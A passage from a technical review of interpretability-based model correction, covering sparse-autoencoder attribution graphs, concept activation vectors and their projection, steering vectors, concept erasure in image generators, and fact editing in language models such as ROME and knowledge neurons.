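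The proposed correction, the *margin graph*, adds the predicted change to every score, including those of inactive latents, and then selects again. On one pair from Pythia-70M, the median error relative to the size of the true change fell from 0.739 to 0.121. For SAEs with a ReLU instead of TopK, the ordinary graph had an error of only 0.075. In these SAEs, a latent's strength rises gradually from zero when it becomes active.

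The margin graph predicts the SAE's latents better than the ordinary graph does, but it predicts the model's output worse. Li inserted each graph's predicted strengths into the model and tested whether they gave the correct change in its preference for a singular or plural verb. The average error was 0.285 with the margin graph, 0.146 with the ordinary graph, and 0.237 when predicting no change.

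The reconstruction error explains the difference. When the SAE replaces latent B with latent C, its reconstruction changes a lot, even if the model's activations barely change. The error vector changes in the opposite direction and cancels most of the change in the reconstruction. Li's test kept the old error vector, so nothing cancelled that change. Many of the latents that appear or disappear after an intervention therefore reflect the SAE's selection rule more than a change in the model.

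A developer who wants to know an intervention's effect on the output should run the model with the intervention. This was also faster in Li's tests, taking 2.9 milliseconds for 48 interventions on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 10.3 for the margin graph. When all 16 active latents were ablated at once, the margin graph was slightly less accurate than the ordinary graph, even for the latents.

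A graph also depends on which SAE is used. Li trained SAEs on the same layers with different random seeds and tried to express each latent of one SAE using the latents of another. Only 20% of the latents matched a single latent in the other SAE, and the rest needed combinations. Translating the graph of one SAE into the latents of another preserved 85% of its squared size when all latents were available, but 47% when only the active ones were. A conclusion that depends on one edge between two latents should therefore be checked with more than one SAE.

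### Interviews with people who steered an image model

Most of these experiments leave out the person who reads the attribution and chooses a change. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) observed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers as they corrected CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Their web tool, SemanticLens, ranks SAE latents by activation times gradient and shows example pictures for each. A slider with values $m$ from −1 to 1 changes a latent's strength from $z$ to $z(1 + m)$, so −1 removes it and 1 doubles it.

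Each session lasted about 40 minutes and had two tasks. In one, text printed on a picture caused the model to misclassify it. In the other, replacing a man with a woman moved the prediction towards a lower-status profession. Participants first saw only the attributions, then got access to the sliders.

Seven of the eight participants recognised the problem with the text, and all recognised the gender bias. All eight corrected both predictions, after an average of 2.1 attempts in the first task and 1.5 in the second. Seven suppressed latents that seemed responsible, while only two amplified latents for the correct answer. The tool ranks latents by their contribution to the wrong prediction, which may have encouraged people to suppress them. One participant fixed the text problem on the fourth attempt without identifying the problem or the latent behind it, so a corrected prediction does not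 prove that the person understood the error.

Before using the sliders, some participants trusted explanations because they sounded plausible. Afterwards, six participants based their trust on how the model had responded. But the model's response to one picture is weak evidence of how it will respond to others. Three participants raised this point themselves, and one of them asked for results on a complete test set.

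Three participants also named ripple effects, where changing one latent could affect others if the latents are not independent. One of them suggested that the tool display a global score, so that users could weigh a local correction against its effects elsewhere. Two others worried that strong steering might reduce the model's overall performance. The participants were answering a question about possible risks, and the study did not measure collateral damage, so it provides no evidence of how common or serious such damage is.

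Eight interviews can show how people use such a tool and what they misunderstand. For example, only one participant correctly described what the slider does, and several thought it changed the model's weights. But eight people are too few to estimate how common a view is. Even if they had been a random sample, a view held by three of them would be compatible with anywhere from 9% to 76% of practitioners holding it.

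The perfect success rate is also a poor guide to harder cases. Labarta and colleagues chose errors with known causes that were visible in the pictures, and every participant did the gender task second, when they already had some practice. The researchers caution against expecting similar success with subtler errors. A study of subtler errors could use spurious features that are hard to see, compare the sliders with attributions alone in separate groups, and measure every correction on pictures the participants had not used.

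## Removing a concept direction from a trained model

Steering CLIP involved choosing among latents that a sparse autoencoder had found without labels. A developer who has examples of an unwanted concept can instead fit a concept activation vector (CAV) to them and subtract that direction from the activations whenever the model runs. This leaves the weights unchanged, and the result depends on how closely the vector matches the concept's direction in the model and on what else the model stores along it.

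### Fitting the vector

To fit a CAV, a developer collects a layer's activations $a_n$ for pictures with the concept (label $t_n = 1$) and without it ($t_n = -1$). The usual method trains a linear classifier on these activations and takes its weight vector as the CAV. With ridge regression, the weights $h$ minimise

$$\sum_n (t_n - h \cdot a_n - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert^2$$

This vector is a filter in Haufe and colleagues' sense, so it also puts weight on neurons that help cancel distractors, the parts of the activations unrelated to the concept.

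Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, reverse the regression and predict the activations from the label. The result, which they call a Pattern-CAV, is

$$h^{\text{pat}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a, t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t)} \;\propto\; \bar{a}_{\text{with}} - \bar{a}_{\text{without}}$$

A Pattern-CAV is the difference between two averages, so distractors that are equally common in both groups cancel out. The overlapping directions from earlier were $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. If $f_2$ is equally common with and without $f_1$, the Pattern-CAV for $f_1$ points along $(1, 0)$, the direction in which the model stores it. The best classifier has weights $(1, -0.75)$, which point 37 degrees away from that direction.

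The classifier's weights also depend on the units of measurement. In a two-dimensional example, Pahde and colleagues multiplied the values on one axis by 1,000. The weight on that axis shrank accordingly, and the weight vector turned away from the concept. Rescaling the activations before training reduces this problem, but developers often skip that step.

Pahde and colleagues tested the vectors on real networks by adding artificial concepts to pictures and recording how the activations changed. They treated this change as the true direction. On three data sets, Pattern-CAVs matched the true direction better than classifier weights did in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16. The classifiers were better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it, so good separation doesn't show that a vector has the right direction.

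*Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer et al., 2024) found the same advantage for a green box inserted into pictures of synthetic birds. In a ResNet18 network, the cosine similarity with the true change was 0.82 for the Pattern-CAV and 0.10 for the classifier's vector. Both vectors were fitted to matching pictures with and without the box. The supplement also reports results for ordinary pictures of skin lesions, some of which contain band-aids. In an EfficientNet-B0 network, the Pattern-CAV for band-aids was practically unrelated to the true change, with a similarity of −0.08. Pasting band-aids onto clean pictures and refitting the vector raised the similarity to 0.45. Developers who can create such pictures should do so, because improving the data may help as much as improving the formula.

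### Testing for entangled vectors

A vector labelled "red" may also respond to triangles. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call the CAV $v_1$ of one concept entangled with a second concept if

$$a^{+} \cdot v_1 > a^{-} \cdot v_1$$

for every example $a^{+}$ with the second concept and every example $a^{-}$ without it. Taken literally, this is very strict. Real classifiers usually label only 80% to 95% of examples correctly even for their own concept. A practical version is to calculate how often the inequality holds for a random pair, which is the AUROC. A value of 1 satisfies the definition, and 0.5 means that the vector doesn't respond to the second concept. The examples should not contain the first concept, since otherwise mere co-occurrence could raise the value.

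Nicolson and colleagues use a quicker test in their experiments. They fit several CAVs for each concept and average the cosine similarities between the CAVs of different concepts. For this they created three versions of Elements, a dataset of synthetic pictures with coloured and textured shapes. When all combinations were equally likely, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity was slightly positive. When red and triangles always occurred together, the two vectors were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

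Vectors for different colours often had negative similarities, because an object that is red can't also be blue. The "red" vector therefore also meant "not blue" and "not green", and adding it to the activations would lower the evidence for the other colours.

The cosine test can mislead when the CAVs are classifier weights. The exact filters for $f_1$ and $f_2$, $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$, have a cosine similarity of −0.6, although each responds only to its own feature. It is safer to apply the vector to labelled examples, as the definition requires.

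Entanglement also affects decisions about what to remove. TCAV, a common test, measures the share of a class's pictures for which a small step along the CAV raises the class score. In the version of Elements where only triangles could be red, TCAV suggested that "red" helped the model recognise striped triangles. But the class depended only on stripes and shape, and the model recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. The model probably didn't need the colour, although perfect accuracy doesn't rule out a small contribution to the score.

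Nicolson and colleagues recommend fitting CAVs in several layers, because TCAV sometimes gave opposite answers in different layers. The choice of examples without the concept also affects a CAV's accuracy. On skin lesion images, CAVs for medical concepts were 50% to 65% accurate when these examples were random pictures, and 60% to 75% accurate when experts had labelled the pictures as lacking the concept.

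### Projection on every input

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, used CAVs to remove spurious features, which they call artefacts. Their method, projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC), adds a step to the model after the chosen layer. Related methods such as A-ClArC and RR-ClArC train the model further instead. If $v$ is the CAV, scaled to length 1, and $\bar{a}^{-}$ is the average activation vector of examples without the artefact, P-ClArC replaces the activations $a$ with

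$$\tilde{a} = a - v \, v^{\top} (a - \bar{a}^{-})$$

Afterwards, every input has the same value along $v$, the average for clean examples. Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from using hurdles as evidence for "horse", and clean pictures have an average value of 2 along the hurdle's CAV. A picture of a horse with a hurdle has a value of 6, a clean picture of a horse has 1, and a clean picture of a zebra has 5, because the zebra's stripes resemble the bars of a hurdle. P-ClArC sets all three to 2. The zebra picture loses evidence that helps distinguish it from a horse, even though it contains no hurdle.

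If the rest of the model is linear with weights $w$, the output changes by

$$w \cdot \tilde{a} - w \cdot a = -(w \cdot v)\,\big(v \cdot (a - \bar{a}^{-})\big)$$

The output for a clean input stays the same only if the input's value along $v$ is exactly average or the output doesn't depend on that direction. Bareeva and colleagues point out that P-ClArC therefore assumes that the model stores all other concepts at right angles to the artefact, so that clean inputs don't vary along $v$.

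In their networks, clean pictures varied a lot. The direction for light reflections on skin also responded strongly to pale skin and white patches, which may be relevant to a diagnosis. For the bird pictures, they had put the green box on a third of the class 0 training pictures and labelled those as class 1. The direction for the box then also responded to clean pictures of class 1 birds.

The table shows the accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures before and after P-ClArC.

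| Network | Clean, before | Clean, after | With box, before | With box, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 98.8% | 40.1% | 12.1% | 100% |
| VGG16 | 98.8% | 59.9% | 27.3% | 0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4% | 91.6% | 6.1% | 3.0% |

ResNet18 was not completely repaired, despite its 100%. Its accuracies and F1 scores match those of a model that assigns every bird to class 0, which is the right answer for every bird with a box. For VGG16, they match those of a model that assigns every bird to class 1.

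A developer who checked the correction only with relevance heatmaps would have considered it a success, because the share of relevance on the box in VGG16 fell from 22.7% to 11.8%. However, accuracy on birds with the box fell to zero.

P-ClArC can also remove several artefacts at once by projecting out all their CAVs. Bareeva and colleagues tried this with ten background objects, each of which appeared with only one of ten bird classes. Accuracy on clean birds fell from 87–93% to 4–11%. In EfficientNet-B0, one object's CAV had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the average direction of a class, so projecting it out also removed most of what identified that class.

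### Making the concept directions orthogonal

A Pattern-CAV ignores distractors only if they are equally common with and without the concept. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, study concepts for which this is not the case, such as "beard" and "necktie" in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 labelled attributes. They fit the CAVs of all concepts together and add a penalty for overlap:

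$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha \, \lVert C C^{\top} - I \rVert_F^2$$

The rows of $C$ are the CAVs, scaled to length 1, so $C C^{\top}$ contains their cosine similarities. The penalty is the sum of the squared entries of $C C^{\top} - I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so it is 0 when every pair of different CAVs has a similarity of 0. Two CAVs with a similarity of 0.6 contribute $2 \times 0.6^2 = 0.72$. A developer can multiply the entries for chosen pairs by a factor $\beta$ before squaring, to separate those pairs more strongly.

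To test removal, Erogullari and colleagues trained VGG16 to recognise blonde hair. They added a timestamp to 40% of the blonde pictures and 0.5% of the others, then a white box to half of the pictures with a timestamp and 10% of those without. The Pattern-CAV for the timestamp should therefore contain 0.4 of the box's direction and some of the direction for blonde hair. If both classes were equally large, 99% of pictures with a timestamp would show blonde people, compared with 38% of those without.

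The comparison used clean pictures and "attacked" pictures, all of which had a timestamp. The original model did much worse on the attacked pictures. P-ClArC with ordinary Pattern-CAVs slightly improved accuracy on the attacked pictures but significantly reduced it on the clean ones. With orthogonalised CAVs ($\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 100$), the corrected model did well on both. The heatmap for the timestamp's CAV also highlighted the box less. This is direct evidence that orthogonalising can reduce collateral damage, though it comes from one network with an artificial artefact.

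In a second test, they added the "necktie" direction to the internal representation of a face generator. The ordinary CAV also produced moustaches and glasses, while the orthogonalised one added the tie with less effect on other attributes. They showed this with example pictures but did not count how often it happened.

#### The weight of the penalty

If $\alpha$ is too large, training can satisfy the penalty with orthogonal directions that no longer detect their concepts. Erogullari and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$ for VGG16 on CelebA. With $\alpha$ between $10^{-4}$ and 1, the directions became orthogonal and still separated the concepts well. The average AUROC rose slightly for small values of $\alpha$ but dropped drastically for large ones.

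An average can hide losses for single concepts. In one run, the vector for "pale skin" became better at detecting its concept and the vector for "young" became worse. A developer who wants to remove one concept should therefore check the AUROC of that concept's vector separately.

#### When the model's own directions overlap

Orthogonal directions are correct only if the model stores the concepts at right angles. Suppose it does for the timestamp and the box. If the classes are equally large and we ignore hair, the two concepts' co-occurrence in the training data would still put their Pattern-CAVs only about 45 degrees apart. Rotating both vectors away from each other by equal amounts until they are at right angles would bring each within one degree of its true direction.

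But if the model's own directions overlap, the same procedure moves the vectors away from those directions. The directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ are 53 degrees apart, so each vector would have to turn by 18 degrees. The new vector for $f_1$ would still respond to $f_2$, with a strength of 0.32 instead of 0.6. Removing it would do less damage to $f_2$ but would also leave part of $f_1$ in place.

Erogullari and colleagues use AUROC, which measures how well a vector separates examples with a concept from those without it, as a proxy for a correct direction. But the results of Pahde and colleagues show that a vector can separate examples well and still point the wrong way. A better check is to paste the concept onto pictures that lack it and compare the change in activations with the vector. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concept directions can't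 all be orthogonal. Erogullari and colleagues explicitly assume far fewer concepts than dimensions.

### Correcting only some inputs

Removing even a perfect concept direction can harm predictions on some inputs, because a concept such as stripes may be spurious for horses but legitimate for zebras. Bareeva and colleagues therefore apply P-ClArC only when a condition is met, and call this reactive correction (R-ClArC). The model first processes the input as usual, then reruns the later layers with corrected activations if the condition holds.

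They tested two conditions and a combination of both. The class condition holds when the model predicts a class associated with the artefact, and the artefact condition holds when a linear classifier detects the artefact in the activations. They also suggest basing the condition on the artefact's relevance to the prediction, or letting an expert decide.

On the skin-lesion data, they corrected for band-aids, skin-marker marks and reflections. The table shows accuracy on clean pictures and on pictures with an added reflection.

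| Network | Pictures | No correction | P-ClArC | Class condition | Artefact condition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Clean | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| ResNet18 | Reflection | 50.1% | 45.1% | 59.5% | 46.2% | 50.3% |
| VGG16 | Clean | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| VGG16 | Reflection | 20.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% | 27.6% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Clean | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% |
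| EfficientNet-B0 | Reflection | 57.9% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 63.0% |

P-ClArC lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 16 to 34 percentage points. Combining both conditions reduced the loss to less than one point. But if a condition fails to detect the artefact, the error is not corrected. In VGG16, P-ClArC raised accuracy on pictures with a reflection by 37 points, but by only 7 with the artefact condition.

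The reflection detector in that network was 93.4% accurate on held-out examples. But there could be up to five clean examples for each one with a reflection, and at five to one, a detector with this accuracy could miss 40% of the reflections. A developer should therefore measure both the share of artefacts that the detector finds and how often it flags clean inputs.

A class condition can also be too broad. In ResNet18, the green box led the model to predict class 1, so Bareeva and colleagues applied the correction to every bird that the model assigned to class 1. This included the clean birds that belonged in that class, and accuracy on clean birds stayed at 40.1%. With the artefact condition, accuracy was 97.6% on clean birds and 97.0% on birds with the box.

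Reactive correction can limit the damage from a bad correction, but it can't make that correction work. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the combined conditions restored the original accuracy on clean birds, but accuracy on birds with the box stayed at its original 27.3% and 6.1% because the correction itself hadn't improved it. When an input does contain the artefact, the correction can still remove legitimate concepts that share the artefact's direction.

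### Overlapping directions in language models

Developers of language models add a direction more often than they remove one. A common kind of steering vector is the average activation for examples with a behaviour minus the average for examples without it. A Pattern-CAV is calculated the same way, so like a Pattern-CAV, the steering vector can also contain other concepts that occur with the behaviour in the examples.

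*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes a vector that makes models produce analogies. The vector overlapped with the direction that makes the model output the word "Imagine", and when it was applied at high strength, the model repeated this word endlessly. Projecting out the directions of "Imagine" and similar words prevented the repetition and shortened the vector by only 1% to 5%. At normal strength, the original and cleaned vectors worked about equally well, so a test at that strength would not have revealed the unwanted component.

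Overlap seems to matter less than whether the vector matches the target direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, compared steering on 38 data sets in six models. The best predictor of success was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{+}) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{-})}$$

Here $\mu$ is the steering vector, and the denominator is the total variance of the activations within the two groups of examples. The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76. They also created synthetic activations from overlapping features, where the ratio correlated strongly with how well the vector matched the true direction (rank correlation 0.91) but not with the largest overlap between any two features (−0.01).

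Overlap may still be harmful. In the synthetic data, the other features had random strengths that didn't depend on the target feature, so they tended to cancel out in the difference between averages. The timestamp and the box would not cancel out this way. Bhattarai and Alhanai also measured only the change in answers to multiple-choice questions, and did not test whether steering damaged the models' writing or other abilities.

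*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) treats the difference between averages as a weighted sum of several concept directions. The parts of these directions perpendicular to the sum cancel out. When a steering vector is estimated from a limited sample, they don't fully cancel, and the remaining perpendicular component affects how well the vector works. On this view, a vector labeled with a single concept can change several.

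Successful steering doesn't prove that a vector is the concept's true direction either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tests five traits in two models and finds that clearly different vectors can produce the same behaviour. Braun likewise used seven kinds of prompt to obtain vectors that had different directions but performed similarly well. This is partly good news for developers, because if several vectors suppress a behaviour equally well, they can choose the one that does the least damage elsewhere.

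### Erasing a concept from an image generator

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, apply this idea to image generators that should not produce nudity or violence. They leave the unwanted direction as it is estimated and remove from it whatever overlaps with the features they want to protect. The method has four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on one layer and find the latents that are more active for unsafe prompts than for safe ones.
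2. Subtract these latents from the activations, run the encoder again, and record which other latents change most. These "coupled" latents are the ones to protect.
3. Add up the contributions of the unsafe latents to get a direction $d$, and remove the part of $d$ that lies in the space spanned by the coupled latents' directions. If the columns of $Q$ are an orthonormal basis of that space, what remains is $d^{*} = (I - Q Q^{\top})\, d$.
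4. Replace the activations $a$ with $a - \lambda d^{*}$.

The readings of the protected directions then stay the same for any $\lambda$, but the subtraction becomes weaker. Protecting $f_2$ while removing $f_1$ leaves $d^{*} = (0.64, -0.48)$, which lowers the reading of $f_1$ by only 0.64. Setting $\lambda$ above 1 can compensate for this. Shi and colleagues found that unsafe content remained when $\lambda$ was below 3, and that unrelated parts of the pictures began to change when it was above 3.

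On a set of unsafe prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced images with 646 detections of exposed body parts. OrthoEraser reduced these to 5, while simply suppressing the unsafe latents reduced them to 17. On harmless prompts, OrthoEraser barely changed the score for how well pictures match their descriptions, from 31.34 to 31.33, while simple suppression lowered it to 30.87.

These are the developers' own results, and the comparison may not isolate the effect of the projection, because all three scores for simple suppression are identical to those reported for an earlier method, SNCE. The protection covers only the coupled latents that the developer selects at one layer, so the changed activations can still affect later layers. On one set of prompts designed to get around safety measures, 34.6% still succeeded, down from 98.7%.

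### Measuring collateral damage

A single accuracy figure can't show whether a correction worked. To check a correction for the timestamp in the hair classifier, a developer would need at least three sets of test pictures.

| Test pictures | What poor results indicate |
|---|---|
| Every class, with the timestamp added | The model still uses the timestamp, or the correction fails |
| The same pictures without the timestamp | The correction damages clean inputs |
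| Pictures with a related concept, such as the box, but no timestamp | The correction also affects that concept |

The timestamp must appear with every class, or a model that always predicts the same class can get a perfect score, as ResNet18 did on birds with the green box. Accuracy should also be reported for each class. On clean skin lesions, EfficientNet-B0 had 51.5% accuracy after P-ClArC, but its F1 score of 8.5% shows that it assigned practically every picture to the most common class.

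Related concepts need their own test set because they may be rare. If only 2% of the clean pictures contain a box, a correction that makes the model misclassify all of them lowers overall accuracy by at most two percentage points. Erogullari and colleagues tested pictures with the timestamp and pictures with no added objects, but not pictures with only the box. A developer can find concepts to test by looking at clean pictures with unusually high values along the CAV. Bareeva and colleagues noticed the pale skin and white patches this way.

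For each concept $c$, the damage can then be defined as

$$D_c = P\big(\text{wrong after the correction} \;\big|\; \text{right before it, contains } c, \text{ no artefact}\big)$$

This counts newly wrong predictions separately, because predictions that happen to improve could hide them in the overall accuracy. The sets also have to be large enough, since a correction that causes no errors on 33 pictures could still have a true error rate as high as 9%. If the developer used some of the pictures to choose the layer, the penalty $\alpha$ or the strength $\lambda$, they need new ones for the final measurement.

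## Editing language models at the neurons or layers an explanation picks out

A developer can permanently correct or erase a single fact in a language model by editing the model's weights. The developer usually scores neurons or layers by how much they contribute to the model's answer, then suppresses or rewrites those with the highest scores.

Most of these methods target the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in each layer, which processes one position in the text at a time. It multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix, applies a non-linear function $\sigma$ and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

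$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W k, \qquad k = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$$

The entries of $k$ are the activations of the MLP's neurons. Each neuron multiplies its column of $W$ by its activation and adds the result to the output. Researchers often compare this to a memory in which the key $k$ identifies a subject, such as Ireland, and $Wk$ is the value stored for it.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons responsible for individual facts in BERT. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and applied integrated gradients to the probability of the correct answer, raising one neuron at a time from zero to its actual activation. Since only that neuron changes along the path, its score equals the drop in probability from ablating it. The score doesn't predict how ablating the neuron affects other facts,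 or what happens when several neurons are ablated together.

For each prompt, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the neurons whose attribution score was at least 20% of the highest, then discarded those that did not recur across different wordings of the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29%, compared with 1.5% for neurons chosen by activation alone.

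Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons, compared with 0.09 for two facts of different kinds. Ablating the neurons for Dublin could therefore damage the model's recall of other capitals. To replace a fact, Dai and colleagues edited only neurons shared by fewer than 10% of the facts of that kind. They subtracted the old answer's word vector from each neuron's column of $W$ and added eight times the new answer's. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with 0% when they edited random neurons.

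Erasing a whole kind of fact is easier because the edit doesn't have to separate one fact from another. Dai and colleagues set the columns of 20 neurons to zero for each of four kinds of fact. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text poorly. Erasing places of birth raised perplexity by 107% on those facts and by 1% on others, while erasing places of work raised it by 141% and 10%.

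Lowering the probability of the correct answer often doesn't change the model's answer. If a 29% drop takes that probability from 0.90 to 0.64, the correct answer is still the most likely one. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites tests in which knowledge-neuron edits succeeded in only 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and the data.

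Niu and colleagues also found a neuron in BERT that supports plural words such as "these". Suppressing it lowered the probability of those words, but also that of "scattered", which is not a plural form but often precedes plural nouns. At most 5.2% of the model's choices between singular and plural changed. They conclude that such neurons hold patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

### Causal tracing and rewriting a layer

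Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used interventions to find the layers that recall a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the first run, the model answers normally, and they record all its internal states.
2. In the second, they add noise to the word vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes the answer wrong.
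3. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one internal state from the first run.

The effect of that state is the rise in the probability of "Seattle" between the second and third runs. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token (word piece) of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered at most 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs at most 1.6. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject while the model processes the end of the subject's name.

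Their editing method, ROME, rewrites one of these MLPs. It calculates the subject's key $k_e$, searches for a value $v_e$ that makes the model give the new answer, and changes $W$ so that the key retrieves this value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_e - W k_e)\,(C^{-1} k_e)^{\top}}{k_e^{\top} C^{-1} k_e}$$

The matrix $C = K K^{\top}$ describes how the keys vary in ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. Among all changes that store the new value exactly, this one alters the values of the other keys least in total squared error.

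On one question-answering test, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time. But Niu and colleagues found that its edits often did not carry over to equivalent statements. After an edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

### Whether localisation predicts editing success

If causal tracing shows where the model stores a fact, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, got right. They edited each fact at several layers, one at a time, and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved.

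At layer 6, the layer ROME normally edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. In most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Their further experiments are more informative because they also used three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most on a task designed to resemble it, in which the edit had to produce the correct answer despite noise in the subject.

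They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in other layers. If so, a developer could overwrite a fact without finding or removing the old one. This is a problem for developers who want to erase private information, because the original may still be in the weights after an edit that seems to have worked.

Niu and colleagues agree that tracing doesn't reliably show where to edit, but reject the conclusion that understanding a model's mechanism may not help to change it. They think researchers should look beyond MLPs to the whole circuit that produces an answer, but have not yet shown that this leads to better edits.

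Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, question whether a successful edit is evidence of where a behavior is located in a model. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, where an earlier method had used linear probes to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between positions. Steering the selected heads with that method's vectors worked much better than steering random ones. But when Wang and Veitch optimized the edit for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the selected one. For five of 24 randomly chosen heads, editing that head alone was as effective as training the whole model.

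A single fact could be more localised than truthfulness, which is a broad behaviour. Still, the experiment shows that weak edits alone can make a location look special. A developer should therefore compare an edit at the selected neurons or layers with an equally well-trained edit elsewhere in the model.

### How an edit to one fact changes others

Even in a suitable layer, the same matrix $W$ stores many other facts. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, calculate what a ROME edit does to them. Multiplying the edited matrix by the key $k_j$ of another fact gives

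$$\hat{W} k_j = W k_j + p(k_e, k_j)\,(v_e - W k_e), \qquad p(k_e, k_j) = \frac{k_e^{\top} C^{-1} k_j}{k_e^{\top} C^{-1} k_e}$$

The bracketed term is the change that the edit makes to its own fact, and $p$ is the fraction of this change that the other fact receives. Since the edit has to change its own fact, the other fact stays the same only if $p$ is zero.

The numerator of $p$ is the dot product of $C^{-1/2} k_e$ and $C^{-1/2} k_j$. Multiplying keys by $C^{-1/2}$ is called whitening, and it rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. For $p$ to be zero, the two keys must be orthogonal after whitening. Orthogonality before whitening is neither necessary nor sufficient.

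If the only keys are the overlapping directions from earlier, $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $C^{-1} f_1 = (1, -0.75)$. This is the dual vector whose dot product is 1 with $f_1$ and 0 with $f_2$, so an edit to the first fact leaves the second unchanged, although their keys overlap. With a third key, $f_3 = (0, 1)$, there are more keys than dimensions, and $C^{-1} f_1$ becomes $(0.82, -0.24)$. An edit that raises the first fact's value by 10 now raises the second's by 3.7 and lowers the third's by 2.9. Some pairs must interfere in this way whenever there are more keys than dimensions.

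#### Repeated edits

After $n$ edits, the value of an unedited fact $j$ has changed by

$$\Delta_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_{e_i}, k_j)\,\big(v_{e_i} - W_{i-1} k_{e_i}\big)$$

where $W_{i-1}$ is the matrix just before edit $i$. For a fact that the developer has edited, only later edits count, so the earliest edits have the most time to deteriorate.

Hu and colleagues write that this interference grows linearly with the number of edits. That is true if the edits' contributions mostly point the same way. If the contributions are independent and average out to zero, they partly cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of the number of edits. A thousand edits would then disturb a fact about 32 times as much as one edit, not 1,000 times.

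#### Overlap in real models

To see how much facts overlap in practice, Hu and colleagues calculated $p$ for every pair of 128 subjects in 11 models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. Some pairs overlapped in every layer of every model. Most values were close to zero, but a few were very large, so an edit may leave most facts almost untouched and change a few completely. Within the same family, the values were more concentrated around zero in larger models.

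In the first layer of four models, $p$ was above 0.95 for Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. Editing that layer to make French Mayakovsky's native language would also make it Bukovsky's. For "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", $p$ reached 1.00 in GPT-J. Hu and colleagues think such pairs are related in meaning, but the names in each pair also end in the same characters. ROME reads the key at the last token of the name, and in the first layer this key may depend mostly on that token. If so, a later layer would separate these pairs better, though it might mix others.

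The derivation shows that edits interfere wherever whitened keys overlap, and the measurements show that the keys do overlap. Hu and colleagues call this overlap the fundamental reason repeated editing fails. But their main experiments measure the overlap, not the damage after a series of edits, so they don't show how much of the failure the overlap causes.

### Erasing private facts with neurons or SAE latents

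If neurons mix several facts, the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might be better targets, although they can mix features too. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao et al., 2025) compared the two in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using public SAEs. Ablating the latents selected for a fact from the residual stream after the MLP lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 85% in both models, compared with about 44% for selected neurons.

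To test permanent erasure, they created PrivacyParaRel, a dataset of 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's social security number. Each fact comes with six differently worded questions. They trained the models on these facts and then tried to erase them.

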